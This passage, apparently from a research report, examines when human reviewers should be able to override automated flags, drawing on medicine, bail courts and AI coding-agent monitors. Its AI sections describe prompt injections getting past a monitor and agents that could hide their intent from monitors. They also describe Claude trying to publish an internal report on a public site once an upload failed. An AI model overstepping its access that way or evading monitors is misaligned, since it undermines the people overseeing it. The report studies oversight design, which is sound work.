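Doctors overrode anaphylaxis alerts less often than ordinary allergy alerts in both settings. But for inpatients, a larger share of the anaphylaxis overrides was unjustified. The last column, the product of the other two, shows that doctors wrongly overrode anaphylaxis alerts more than twice as often as ordinary allergy alerts. The opposite was true for outpatients, whose anaphylaxis overrides were all justified, though the table gives no case counts, so this result may rest on very few overrides.

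The intensive-care study that tracked harm shows the same pattern as the inpatient figures. Experts judged that overrides were justified in 89% of 248 cases where the drug exactly matched a recorded allergy, but in only 69% of 29 cases where the reaction could be life-threatening. Because the second group is so small, its true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

Overrides of severe alerts could be justified less often even if doctors think just as clearly when a patient could die. Alerts about severe reactions may be correct more often, in which case a larger share of overrides would be wrong with equally good review. Experts may also demand more evidence before they excuse an override that could kill someone, and they would be right to, because a larger loss from a missed danger lowers the override threshold. But "justified" would then be a stricter test for severe alerts than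 for mild ones, so the two percentages wouldn't measure the same thing.

### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Overrides are easier to evaluate in courts than in hospitals because it is fairly clear what a bail judge is trying to predict. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial, and by law could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended jail for about the riskiest 16% of defendants.

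An algorithm's recommendation to jail a defendant works like a flag, and a judge who releases the defendant overrides it. Judges released 54% of the flagged defendants. They also jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released.

Of the defendants released despite a flag, 29% missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those released on the algorithm's recommendation. These figures leave out everyone the judges kept in jail, so they don't show that 71% of the overrides were right.

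Suppose a judge releases 50 of 100 flagged defendants, and 15 of those released get into trouble. If 25 of the 50 she jailed would also have got into trouble, she jailed the riskier half and chose well. If only 5 would have, she jailed the safer half and would have done better to swap the groups. The court's records are the same in both cases, because they show only that 30% of the people she released got into trouble.

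Angelova and colleagues got around this using the court's rota, which assigns cases to whichever judge is on shift, so every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release almost everyone, which gives evidence of how the defendants jailed by stricter judges would tend to behave if released. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if every defendant were released.

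They then repeated the exercise for defendants below each risk score to see how the algorithm would have done. If the court had released only the lowest-scoring 84.5% of defendants, for instance, about 13.8% would have got into trouble. Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look bad just for being lenient.

The judges released 83% of defendants overall. For every 1,000 defendants, their results compare with two alternatives as follows:

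| Who chooses the 830 defendants to release | Misconduct rate | Defendants who get into trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judges | 15.9% | 132 |
| A lottery | 14.7% | 122 |
| The algorithm | 13.5% | 112 |

On average, then, the judges chose worse than a lottery would have. According to the study, even releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released. But the number of defendants who committed misconduct would have risen from 132 to 147 per 1,000, because more people would have been free.

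The study estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than a lottery. The first figure is reliable, staying between 87% and 98% across different methods. The second is much less reliable, falling to 41% without an adjustment for the time of each shift and rising to 92% with another change in method.

These results cover all of the judges' departures from the algorithm, and more than half of those were decisions to jail someone the algorithm would have released, so they don't measure overridden flags alone. It is also unclear how many flags the judges meant to override. Of the defendants who went free despite a flag, 82% did so on money bail. If a judge set bail high expecting that the defendant couldn't pay, and a relative then paid it, the case would still count as an override.

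### What sets the better judges apart

About one judge in ten beat the algorithm. Individual judges' results are too noisy to tell with confidence which ones did, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the 62 judges into 43 who very probably did worse than the algorithm and 19 who may have matched or beaten it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the difference isn't just luck.

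The two groups of judges departed from the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. A court administrator therefore couldn't have used override rates to decide which judges to trust. Experience and law degrees didn't clearly separate the groups either. Only a background in police work did, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

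The better judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker group was much less willing to release people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether they will get into trouble. In a survey, 73% of the better group gave a lot of weight to defendants' financial resources when setting bail, compared with 35% of the weaker group. For mental health, the figures were 64% and 24%. These percentages come from only 11 judges in the better group and 17 in the weaker group.

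Better judges were also more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol treatment as a condition of release. If supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges may have done well because of the conditions they set rather than because they knew whom to release.

One part of the study comes close to an experiment on stakes. Judges occasionally heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendants. Over the following four shifts, the judges' release rate still fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop came from the weaker group, while the better group's release rate hardly changed.

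A case that vividly reminded judges what a wrong release can lead to seems to have made them more cautious but no more accurate. As far as the data can show, the defendants they still released afterward behaved no better than those released before.

Fear of blame may affect how often judges go against an algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions in borderline cases rose by 30% to 40%. She attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. If that applies elsewhere, judges probably go against a recommendation mainly when they feel confident, which makes the poor quality of those decisions more worrying.

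### Whether judges do better on serious cases

Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis for several kinds of case, mainly to check that the overall result held up. Two of these checks bear on severity:

| Cases and outcomes counted | Judges who did worse than the algorithm | Judges who did worse than a lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All cases, any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| All cases, violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
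| Defendants charged with a felony | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants charged with something less serious | 80% | 80% |

Most judges chose better than random selection would have in felony cases and worse in non-felony cases. This fits the view that people check more carefully when the stakes are higher. But felony defendants may also be easier to tell apart, and judges did worse than the algorithm about as often in both kinds of cases.

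The seriousness of a charge is also different from the risk of releasing the defendant. The greatest harm to the public from a wrong release is a violent crime, and judges were no better at avoiding violent crimes than at avoiding misconduct in general. The study doesn't report separately for serious and minor cases how often judges were right to override a flag, so it doesn't show whether overrides improve as the stakes rise.

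### Cases where reviewers knew better

Staff at child-abuse hotlines decide which reports to investigate. Chouldechova (2022) studied an office where a glitch sometimes made a risk-scoring tool show staff the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, and they often corrected its mistakes. If they had followed the tool blindly, or gone against it only because they disliked it, they would have treated right and wrong scores alike. They must have been drawing on something other than the score, such as what the caller had told them.

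This is some of the best evidence that overrides can add knowledge, because the glitch created errors unrelated to the staff's opinions. But a corrected score is still only an estimate of the danger to a child. The comparison is also between right and wrong scores, not between mild and severe allegations, so it doesn't show whether staff corrected the tool more reliably when a child's life was at risk.

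Parole officers can also override a risk score by supervising someone more or less closely than it indicates. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees consistently reoffended less when officers chose closer supervision. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so this doesn't necessarily mean the officers knew something the score didn't reflect. It also takes officers' time and restricts parolees' freedom. The finding does show that overrides toward caution need to be evaluated separately from overrides toward leniency, which include every override of a safety flag.

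*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) is a study of a language model and human reviewers in court. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which means the other side wins without a trial. The study examined 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had done this. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have stopped the judgment altogether. The court's staff have about four minutes for each case.

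The researchers built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements, flags any that the case fails and cites the relevant lines in the documents. They had 66 law students review cases, some with the assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted wrong advice on questions that unaided students got right. They were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and by about one percentage point on average across all seven, so they must have corrected more mistakes than they introduced. The advantage is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what happened with the bail judges. One likely reason is that the students could click on a citation to check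 whether the document supported the advice, while judges can't check a prediction about a defendant's future behavior when they make their decision.

Worledge and colleagues report accuracy by how serious the defect was:

| Type of defect | Number of defects | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should stop the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
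| The creditor could correct it | 44 | 86% | 89% |

For the most serious defects, the improvement is one extra case out of 11. Students with the assistant still missed two, and the table doesn't show whether they overrode correct flags or the assistant had missed those defects too. The students also had nothing at stake, because the court had already decided these cases and everyone got the same $100 gift card.

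### Records that would answer the question

None of these studies directly measures whether the quality of overrides changes with severity. An organisation that reviews flags could find out from its own records if it kept the right ones:

- how much a missed danger and a needless stop could each cost, written down before anyone decides;
- what the monitor showed the reviewer, and what else the reviewer looked at;
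- what the reviewer decided, separately from what happened afterwards;
- whether the danger was real, for a random sample of both upheld and overridden flags.

Recording the decision separately would have shown which bail judges meant to release a flagged defendant. The record also has to include later changes of mind. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* notes that many doctors who cancelled a prescription after an alert then ordered it again. The study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A simpler log would have recorded that the doctor heeded the warning.

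The experts who judge the sample shouldn't know what the reviewer decided. They should judge separately how likely the danger was and whether the override was wise given the stakes. If they judge only whether the override was wise, a stricter standard for severe cases will look like worse reviewing, as may have happened with the allergy alerts.

Collecting enough severe cases would take a long time. In the running example, reviewers get 2,088 flags a month, of which 90 are real dangers. If a tenth of the flags concern live systems and are as accurate as the rest, only about nine real dangers a month involve those systems. The company would need about a year to estimate the reviewers' catch rate on these dangers to within 10 percentage points, even if it investigated every flag on a live system.

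But the company can find out what would have happened much more easily than a court can. When a developer stops a command, an engineer can later run it on a copy of the system and see what it deletes.

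## Whether the person or the monitor should have the last word

Running a stopped command on a copy of the system can show whether the flag was right, but only afterwards. Someone has to decide what to do when the flag appears, and the company has to settle in advance how much power that person has. It could let the developer dismiss any flag with a click, or prevent her from dismissing some of them. People who hold the four views favour different arrangements because they expect reviewers to make different mistakes.

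### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What happens if the developer wants to override | View that favours it | Main cost | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free override | She clicks, and the deletion runs | Higher stakes make people check | Very little | She clicks without checking |
| Written reason | She first explains why the flag is wrong | People choose what they can defend | A minute or two per override | She types a stock phrase |
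| Second reviewer | A colleague has to agree | Higher stakes make people check | Two people's time | The colleague trusts her and doesn't look |
| Escalation | A senior engineer decides | Too many weak flags matter most, since the senior engineer sees only a few | Delay, and an expensive person's time | She never passes on the cases she is wrongly sure about |
| Hard stop | She can't run it | Higher stakes turn people away from the machine | Every false flag becomes a needless stop | Rare legitimate cases get stuck, or people work around the monitor |

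People who tire of approving actions one at a time often start approving them in advance. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written the same rule for its coding agent, Codex. One settings file there always allowed the agent to launch another agent with its checks turned off. If people could freely override a monitor's flags and most of the flags were false, they would probably start approving flagged actions in advance too.

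Requiring a written reason, or adding any other small obstacle, makes overriding a little more work than upholding. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required a password to override drug interaction alerts, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. The obstacle has to apply to overriding, because extra paperwork for upholding a flag would push reviewers toward overriding.

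A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer of the month's 2,088 flags wrongly overrides 40% of the 90 real ones and wrongly upholds 10% of the 1,998 false ones. Every override then goes to a colleague who is just as good, makes mistakes independently and can still stop the action. The colleague cuts the missed dangers from 36 to about 14, but raises the needless stops from about 200 to about 380. If each look takes $30 of somebody's time and a needless stop costs $500, the monthly totals are:

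| Arrangement | A missed danger costs $5,000 | A missed danger costs $50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | $343,000 | $1,963,000 |
| Two independent reviewers | $379,000 | $1,027,000 |
| Hard stop on every flag | $999,000 | $999,000 |

The second reviewer isn't worth the money with the smaller loss. With the larger one, two reviewers cost about the same as a hard stop, and both are far cheaper than one reviewer. But if the second reviewer just approves whatever the first decided, the company spends an extra $55,000 a month and catches nothing more.

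There is a simple test for when to take the override away. Let q be the share of a reviewer's overrides that let a real danger through. Leaving reviewing time aside, an override costs qL on average, while a hard stop in the same cases would cost (1 − q)C. Letting the reviewer override is therefore cheaper when

q < C/(C + L)

This applies the override threshold to a reviewer's record instead of a single flag. The reviewer in the example makes about 1,834 overrides a month and 36 of them are wrong, so q is about 2%. That is well below the 9.1% threshold for the smaller loss but about twice the 1% threshold for the larger one. She therefore shouldn't have the last word on the systems where a mistake costs $50,000, even though 98% of her overrides are right.

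### Warnings graded by severity

A company can treat some flags differently from others. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals whose prescribing systems used the same service to detect drug interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and made the most severe ones hard stops. The other displayed all alerts the same way. The researchers counted 71,350 alerts over a year.

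| | Graded alerts | Ungraded alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

Doctors had no way to override a hard stop, so the 100% figure doesn't reflect their judgment. The moderate alerts are more informative. Acceptance of these was nearly three times as high at the hospital with grades, and a hard stop can't explain that difference. Grading may have helped doctors see which alerts deserved attention. But the comparison used existing records from two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, and a higher acceptance rate isn't necessarily better if many of the alerts were false.

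Doctors at the ungraded hospital accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, although the display did not distinguish between them. They seem to have recognised some of the danger for themselves. But they still overrode about two-thirds of the most severe alerts, which is the best argument in this study for a hard stop.

The severe alerts must also have been rare at the graded hospital, because the overall acceptance rate was only 29%, the same as for the moderate alerts, even though clinicians accepted every severe one. Rarity may make hard stops tolerable. TechTarget's report on a review of hard stops in hospitals mentions a study in which clinicians accepted them well, probably because they seldom appeared.

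### A hard stop with side effects

A randomised trial in Philadelphia tested a hard-to-override alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Brian Strom, who led the trial, called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine. The case for a hard stop was therefore at least as strong here as for any other drug alert.

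Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one, the computer blocked orders for the two drugs together unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. Strom called this a "nearly hard stop". In the other, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist contact the clinician about the combination. The trial therefore compared a block that was hard to override with something close to a second reviewer.

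Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the first group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the second. An order counted as dropped if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes, so a clinician who reordered it after 15 minutes still counted as having heeded the alert.

The university's review board ended the trial after six months. Two patients had waited too long for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying that the system "actually hurt people".

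If the first group had responded like the second, about 26 of its 194 orders would have changed instead of 111. The near-hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders and delayed treatment four times, or about 21 changed orders for each delay. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the stop was worth having only if it prevented a serious bleed in more than one of every 21 orders it changed. The results don't show whether it did, because they don't include a count of bleeds.

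The review board had first rejected the trial because the hard stop seemed so certain to work that it would be unethical to leave the other patients with the pharmacist. Penn's hospitals later went back to the pharmacist. About 300 patients a year there still received both drugs, and some, including certain patients with HIV, needed both. An absolute hard stop would have prevented all of them from getting the combination. The four delays suggest that a hospital with hard stops needs somebody who can lift one within minutes, and the pharmacist could have done this.

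Few other trials are strong enough to settle the question. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of studies on prescribing alerts, found that only two of 13 randomised trials concealed which group the next participant would join. Without that precaution, researchers can steer participants toward a group, even unintentionally.

### What AI companies do now

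OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from asking people to approve each action. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, which controls which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. When the agent requests an action the sandbox doesn't allow, a second AI agent approves or denies it. OpenAI calls this second agent a reviewer, but in this report's terms it is a monitor that can block actions.

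Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Number of actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the monitor | 720 |
| Approved by the monitor | 713 |
| Denied by the monitor | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under the old arrangement, the user would have had to answer 720 requests. Three requests are few enough to read properly, which is what people who blame overrides on weak flags would want. But these are the cases where the agent found no other way to continue, so a user who wants the work finished has a strong reason to approve them.

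The count doesn't show how many of the seven denials were right, or whether any of the 713 approvals were wrong. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, the monitor denied 90.3% of harmful actions by an overeager agent and 99.3% of actions that followed from three kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The second rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included all the kinds of attack it tested, though its researchers thought many of the extra misses weren't serious. Testers also found ways to mislead the monitor into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the monitor doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make its request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

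A user who disagrees with a monitor's denial can't always overrule it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the user can pick a recent denial and approve that exact action for one more try. The monitor then reviews the action again, with the user's approval as context, and can still refuse if the rules don't let users override that kind of denial. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the program interrupts the agent's current turn. The user can bypass this process by choosing a mode with full access, unless the employer has ruled that out. An employer's settings take precedence over the user's, so in a company that uses them, whoever writes the policy has the last word.

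Anthropic draws the line by type of action. Its classifier is designed never to approve a few kinds, such as sending out secrets, and companies can add rules that hold even when their own staff ask for an exception. Staff can still get around these rules by leaving auto mode, but that is a deliberate override. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision.

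Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Its own testers missed most dangerous commands, but a production change can go to someone who has an hour to read it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour, in which people approve the system as a whole and watch it while it runs, but decide individual cases only above a certain value or when the person affected is vulnerable.

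Attackers are another reason not to rely on the monitor alone. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack agents with prompt injections. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. The tests are weak evidence for comparing the companies, because Anthropic paid for them and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. They are more useful for comparing OpenAI's two settings, and suggest that the monitor stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A person might catch some of the rest, though an attacker can also try to fool the person.

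### The case for human authority

Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The rule will not apply until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the law lists, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that lawmakers have postponed both dates, the first from August 2, 2026.

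The strongest practical argument for letting people override the monitor is that they sometimes have information that the monitor lacks, and a hard stop keeps them from acting on it. The Philadelphia doctors knew that some patients needed both drugs, and the child-abuse hotline staff knew enough to correct wrong risk scores.

The moral argument for letting a person override the system doesn't depend on people being more accurate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for real human control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The book gives the example of a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and denied someone food. The system took no account of the country's constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable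 person was effectively responsible for the denial. If the shopkeeper had been able to override the system, he or she could have given the person rice.

Article 14 treats the power to stop a system and the power to override its output as parts of the same protection. With a safety monitor, however, stopping the agent upholds the flag, while overriding the monitor lets the agent continue. A company can let everyone stop an agent but limit who may approve a flagged action. The article probably allows this, since it requires powers that are "appropriate and proportionate" and measures that match the risk.

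The law's rule for remote biometric identification is lopsided in a similar way. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. One person is enough to discard a match. The rule makes it harder to act on a match because a false one can lead to action against an innocent person. With a flagged deletion, ignoring the flag is usually more dangerous than acting on it, so the same reasoning would require two people to override the flag and only one to uphold it.

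### Reviewers who mainly absorb the blame

Critics reply that the person with the last word often has little real control over the decision. Suppose the developer has one minute to decide, no access to the cloud console and a manager who wants the release out today. If she approves the deletion and the bookings disappear, her name is in the log, and the company can say that a human made the decision.

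The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that people mostly can't do what oversight policies require, and that these policies give officials cover for using flawed systems. He would make agencies show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also raises the concern about overseers who answer for outcomes they couldn't effectively influence, and adds that very accurate systems can leave them feeling useless.

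This criticism is convincing about nominal reviewers, but it doesn't follow that the monitor should have the last word. The critics are really objecting to reviewers getting full blame and very little power, and a company could fix that in two ways. It could give the developer ten minutes, access to the console and the right to delay the release. Or it could remove her from the decision and accept responsibility for whatever the monitor does, which would at least acknowledge that the monitor is in control.

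Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to have real power. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A developer who hasn't managed a database by hand for a year may not know what to look for in the console.

Several of their proposals would change the five arrangements. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. This is difficult with a safety flag, because the flag is what brings the case to the reviewer. But the program could hide the monitor's explanation until the developer has written down what she thinks the command will delete. For serious cases, it could then prompt her to state the assumption her approval rests on. Both prompts would be harder to answer with a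 stock phrase than a box marked "reason" would be.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Reviews of coding agents' work routinely break this rule, since the user who wants the task finished is also the reviewer. A separate reviewer may be too expensive for a small company, but a hospital or bank could send flags on live systems to somebody outside the project. Other proposals include enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI.

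Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has tested the full set on people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike tools that make them think harder. A reviewer who finds the questions annoying could switch the checks off, as many Claude Code users already do.

They also describe how poor review could make agents worse. Developers often treat people's approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and may train later versions on them. If tired reviewers approve anything with a confident summary, training will favour confident summaries over safe actions. They predict this effect but did not measure it. If they are right, a careless approval does harm beyond the case at hand, which is a reason to keep hurried approvals out of the training data whether the person or the monitor has the last word.

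### A flag that did not reach the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that broke the company's rules. Its owner had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI said in a letter to a Canadian minister that people then reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning".

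On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself, according to the authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

Reports differ about who decided not to call the police. About a dozen employees discussed the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that some of them recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. The Decoder also describes the decision as management's, but Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the employees made it. He and The Decoder both rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, so their accounts aren't independent. *New lawsuits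 claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendations. OpenAI denies this. On October 30, 2026, The Canadian Press reported that the company was also contesting a demand from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the case.

If the lawsuits' allegations are true, escalation moved the decision from people who had studied the account to people who also had to protect the company's reputation. Senior reviewers have more authority than junior ones, but they often have different responsibilities and answer to different people. A company can reduce the risk that those responsibilities influence the decision by sending such cases to someone senior whose job doesn't depend on publicity or sales, and by recording what the first reviewers recommended.

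OpenAI's threshold may have mattered more than who applied it. The "credible and imminent" standard is mainly about how likely and how close the danger is. The override threshold also depends on the size of the loss. When eight people could die, a fairly small probability can justify calling the police.

But calling the police can also do harm. The police might question a harmless teenager or a novelist, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. If thousands of users write about violence for each one who commits it, the police would soon have to sort through many weak flags themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether the decision was unreasonable at the time without knowing how many similar accounts turned out to be harmless, and knowing how the case ended makes the decision look worse. It is also unclear whether a call eight months earlier would have prevented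 the shooting.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold above which AI companies must alert the police. Such a rule would work like a hard stop, since neither reviewers nor executives could withhold a case above the threshold from the police. They could presumably still report one below it.

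## How to test reviewers in a working system

A company choosing among the five arrangements needs to know which mistakes its own reviewers make. Hard stops waste money if reviewers already check serious flags carefully, and asking for written reasons does little for reviewers who get too many false flags to handle. The company can find out which mistakes its reviewers make by rating the stakes of each flag, logging decisions, having other people review a sample of them, and adding test cases to the queue.

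### Grading the stakes before anyone sees the flag

The company should decide in advance how much it could lose from each mistake, because everybody will remember the flag as serious after an accident, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a flag has a reason to call it minor. The simplest way is to grade systems instead of flags. Engineers list the company's databases, storage volumes and access keys, and for each one write down the loss from a missed danger and from a needless stop. When the monitor flags a command, the program looks up whatever the command would touch. The agent's description isn't enough to establish this, since the agent at PocketOS was working in staging when it deleted the live data.

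*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI systems that build and test software, grades actions partly by how much harm a mistake would do and how quickly someone could undo it. It treats reversibility as the most important criterion. By that standard, deleting a volume that has a tested backup elsewhere is less serious than deleting a volume and its backups.

Two grades are enough to begin with. In the running example, a needless stop costs $500, and a missed danger costs $5,000 in the lower grade and $50,000 in the higher. The reviewer should see the grade beside the flag. If she doesn't know that the company's bookings are on the volume, we can't learn from her decision how she responds to high stakes.

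### Logging the decision

For each flag, the log should record when it appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when she decided. It should also record how many flags were waiting, how many she had already handled that day and whether she opened the cloud console. Noting upcoming release dates helps too. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, and the clicks look the same in each case.

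CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), an aviation security newsletter, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rates began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

Review times are easy to misread, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Comparing the override rate with the monitor's error rate is more informative. If 96% of a monitor's flags are false and a reviewer upholds nearly every flag, she probably isn't checking them.

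### Having someone else decide again

The log records what reviewers did but not whether they were right. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies re-examine random samples of their systems' research work, record what human review each item had received, and report the defects by severity. A company can re-examine a random sample of its monitor's flags in the same way.

A study of breast cancer screening supports hiding the original decision from the people who re-examine a flag. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) used data on more than a million women in England whose mammograms each had two readers. Second readers who could see the first reader's decision were more likely to agree when that decision was to call the woman back for more tests. The screening centres differed in other ways, so the evidence isn't conclusive,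 but hiding the decision takes very little effort.

Re-review gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate when most flags are false. Suppose reviewers get the usual 2,088 flags in a month and uphold 150, including 45 of the 90 real ones. The other 45 are among the 1,938 flags they overrode. The company re-examines all 150 upheld flags and a random 200 of the overridden ones. It should expect to find about five real dangers among the 200, each of which stands for nearly ten in the full set. If it finds five, the estimated catch rate is 48%, close to the true 50%. But the sample could easily contain three or eight by chance, which would make the estimate 61% or 37%.

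### Adding seeded flags

Seeded flags are test cases with known right answers that the company places among the real flags. Since the company knows which seeded flags are dangerous, it doesn't have to search through hundreds of overrides to find a few mistakes.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing how people and AI systems judge scientific work, recommends starting with a case whose answer someone has established independently, then changing one thing. For a coding agent, an engineer could take a clean-up command known to be harmless and change only the volume it deletes. Deleting test data that a colleague still needs would put $5,000 at risk, while deleting the live bookings would put $50,000 at risk. Because the commands are otherwise identical, a difference in catch rates is probably due to the stakes. Real flags don't allow as clean a comparison, because live systems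 tend to get different commands and more senior reviewers.

The program must block the seeded command even if the reviewer approves it. If she upholds the flag, the program should notify her that the command was a test, before she wakes the database team.

Reviewers also have to agree that a seeded danger is dangerous. When Yan asked people to approve every action of a simulated agent, 30 of 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of 34 allowed an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling. The study counted both as overreach. If a company used the phone call as a seeded danger, it would mostly learn that its reviewers disagreed with its rules.

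Some seeded flags should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who upholds every flag would get a perfect score. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them safe. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, and 24% when they saw a display that spelled out the combined effect of the agent's steps. Approvals of safe requests also fell, from 92% to 86%, which a test with only dangerous requests would not have shown.

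### How many seeded flags to use

Suppose the company wants to know whether reviewers who catch 80% of seeded dangers at low stakes catch only 60% at high stakes. Let a and b be the two catch rates and m their average. The number of dangerous seeded flags needed at each level is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. With a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and m = 0.7, the formula gives

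n = (1.270 + 0.531)² / 0.04 ≈ 81.1

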